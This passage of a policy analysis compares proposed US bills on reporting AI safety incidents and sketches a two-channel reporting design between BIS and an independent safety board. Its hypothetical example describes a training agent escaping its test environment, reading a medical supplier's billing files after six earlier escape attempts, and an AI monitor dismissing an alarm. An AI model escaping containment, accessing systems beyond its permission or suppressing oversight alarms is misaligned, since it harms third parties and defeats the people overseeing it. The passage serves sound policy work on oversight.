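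To keep verifiers honest, the July FRONTIER Act would require them to show that they were independent of the AI industry before they could get a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though they might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

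Anthropic's draft bill, circulated in Congress in 2026, has a weaker safeguard. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The government could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and charging developers a fee, much as New York will charge developers to fund its new AI office.

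### What a report can set in motion

Under Moran's bill, a report would mostly lead to requests for more information. The Commerce Department could subpoena records, take testimony and make a company supply what it had left out, which would be enough for an official working on industrial policy. But the department would get no new power to stop a model, so a safety official who read that one was out of control would have to find another law to act under.

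The July FRONTIER Act would go further. According to the Washington Examiner, it would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous to release. But the standard for verifiers is permissive, requiring only enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to produce $5 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 billion in damage, because the expected loss is only $1 billion. The bill would thus mix promotion with safety oversight by having verifiers estimate a model's benefits as well as its risks.

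Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. Its wording mirrors California's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Evaluators who found such a danger would have until 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. If they spotted it in the first week of a six-week assessment, they could wait more than five weeks and still meet the deadline.

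Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew angry criticism from safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The federal government has no clear power to stop one now, but the draft would also override some state laws and write a very high threshold into federal law, which helps explain the criticism. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

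Two proposals from the first week of December are much stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

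Developers have more reason to write reports cautiously when those reports can trigger drastic responses. Strict powers therefore work better when officials can examine the model themselves, as they could under the SAFE AI Act. When officials rely on companies to describe their own failures, they will probably learn more if a report leads first to questions and repairs.

### The bills side by side

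| Proposal | Reports or tests, and timing | Recipient | Strongest power | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers report evasive behaviour, weight theft, dangerous abilities and some near misses within 7 days, or sooner if danger is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | Fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules | Introduced in June |
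| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | New under secretary in Commerce | An attorney general can ask a court to block a model | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations evaluate models | New regulator in Commerce | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised by Representative Trahan |
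| SAFE AI Act | Developers report incidents; government evaluators test models before internal or external use | New regulator in Commerce, with CAISI | Government can halt a model or limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate models before release | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Commerce | Government can block a model, but only above a very high threshold | Under revision |

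*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July FRONTIER Act, whose 72-hour deadline matches those of New York and Illinois. But the bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly, dropping the injury condition that California attached to stolen weights and loss of control. The theft of a model by foreign spies would therefore count even if nobody got hurt, and the Hugging Face break-in probably would too, provided the model was above the compute threshold. Representative Suhas Subramanyam still wanted to add containment language after that attack, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

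Congress has also become more willing to leave state laws alone. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December all leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is described as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would then have to keep filing state reports alongside the federal ones.

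None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, so at least that many AI bills may be ahead of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, so sponsors would have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with sponsors from both parties, but they think its timetable is its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

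### A design with two channels

A government that wanted both kinds of information could combine parts of these proposals. Every quarter, the largest developers and cloud companies would send BIS a survey covering the chips they own or rent, their electricity contracts, main suppliers, finances and planned training runs.

Safety reports would go to a board that is outside the Commerce Department and the Pentagon and has no role in promoting or buying AI. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident they reasonably suspected, or 24 hours if the danger was continuing. They would also report serious near misses and summarise each month how they were using unreleased models. Evaluators working inside the companies would send the board their unredacted findings.

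A written rule would control what passed between the two.

| Information | Rule |
|---|---|
| Developers' names, cluster sizes, suppliers and planned runs | BIS sends them to the board automatically |
| Theft of model weights | The board tells BIS and the intelligence agencies the same day |
| A serious fault in a model the government uses or plans to buy | The board sends the agencies concerned a formal warning with the model's name, the likely effect and suitable precautions |
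| Numbers of incidents and near misses | The board sends BIS quarterly totals for the whole industry |
| Logs, interviews, test transcripts and individual near misses | The board keeps them |
| Use of safety reports in contract or subsidy decisions | Forbidden, except for formal warnings |

An inspector general would check once a year that both offices had followed the rule.

In a hypothetical incident, an agent in training leaves its test environment on a Monday through a flaw in a cloud company's network software. It logs in to a medical supplier's billing system and reads 40 files. The developer notices on Wednesday morning. Because the agent may still have working passwords, the developer has until Thursday morning to notify the board.

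The board tells the supplier to change its passwords and orders the developer to preserve its logs. It then looks up the cloud company in the BIS survey, finds that two other developers rent machines there, and warns them on Friday. The board needed the incident report to identify the flaw and the survey to find out who else was exposed to it.

The board also finds that the Pentagon plans to install the same model the following week. It formally warns the Pentagon that the model may try to leave its assigned network, and includes advice on firewalls. The Pentagon can postpone the installation, but it doesn't receive the logs, which show six earlier escape attempts. Meanwhile, an embedded evaluator discovers that an AI monitor dismissed an alarm that went off on Monday. The developer agrees to send such alarms to a person, and the board checks a month later that it has done so. The board publishes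 a short account once the cloud company has repaired its software.

### Where the design could fail

The design would make companies do some work twice. If the survey took the 333 hours a year that BIS estimated in 2024, and a fifth of that time went to questions already answered in the safety reports, each company would spend about 67 hours a year on duplicate work. That would be a nuisance for a frontier developer, but manageable.

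Leaks are a more serious worry. If each office had a 2% chance of a major breach in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%. A thief who broke into one office would get only part of the information, but the board's part would include the most dangerous material. The board would therefore need very good security from its first day, which is hard for a new agency.

The rule also deliberately keeps near-miss reports from BIS, so its officials could unknowingly recommend a loan to a developer with a dozen near misses. Giving them each company's total would help, but it would make the most honest developer look like the most dangerous one. The design therefore relies on the board to issue a formal warning when a pattern becomes serious. If the board hesitated, the Pentagon could install a faulty model while another part of the government had evidence of the fault.

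Industry totals may not hide which developer had an incident either. There are only about five frontier developers, so if the quarterly count rises from zero to one just after a well-known outage, readers will probably guess whose incident it was.

Congress would also have to create the board and authorise BIS to share its survey answers. The Defense Production Act restricts the disclosure of confidential answers, and a developer could object if BIS passed them to a safety agency without clear legal authority. Until Congress acted, the government could set up only the part of the system that serves industrial policy.

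### The case for a single regime

A single office in Commerce could start sooner, because CAISI and BIS already exist there. It would also need fewer specialists. With so few developers to oversee, two agencies might compete for the same small group of engineers who can understand a report on an escaped agent.

The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of development is another reason to combine industrial and safety reporting. CAISI could set limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. To enforce a limit on computing power, it would need to know how many chips a company had and how the company was using them. Hardware data would then be essential to safety oversight, and an office with all the information could spot a company whose chip purchases didn't match its account of its research.

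Industrial decisions might also improve. An official who knew about a developer's near misses could make a loan conditional on better containment, whereas under the two-channel design the official would have to wait for a formal warning.

The argument for separate recipients depends largely on candour, since companies will tell a neutral body things they would hide from a customer. It weakens as more of the evidence comes from outsiders, because a developer can leave an awkward event out of its own report but has much less control over what an embedded examiner sees. If government evaluators worked inside every frontier developer, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, a single regime would lose less information than it would today. But under a single regime, the Commerce Secretary would still have to decide whether to halt a model that the Commerce Department was helping to sell abroad.
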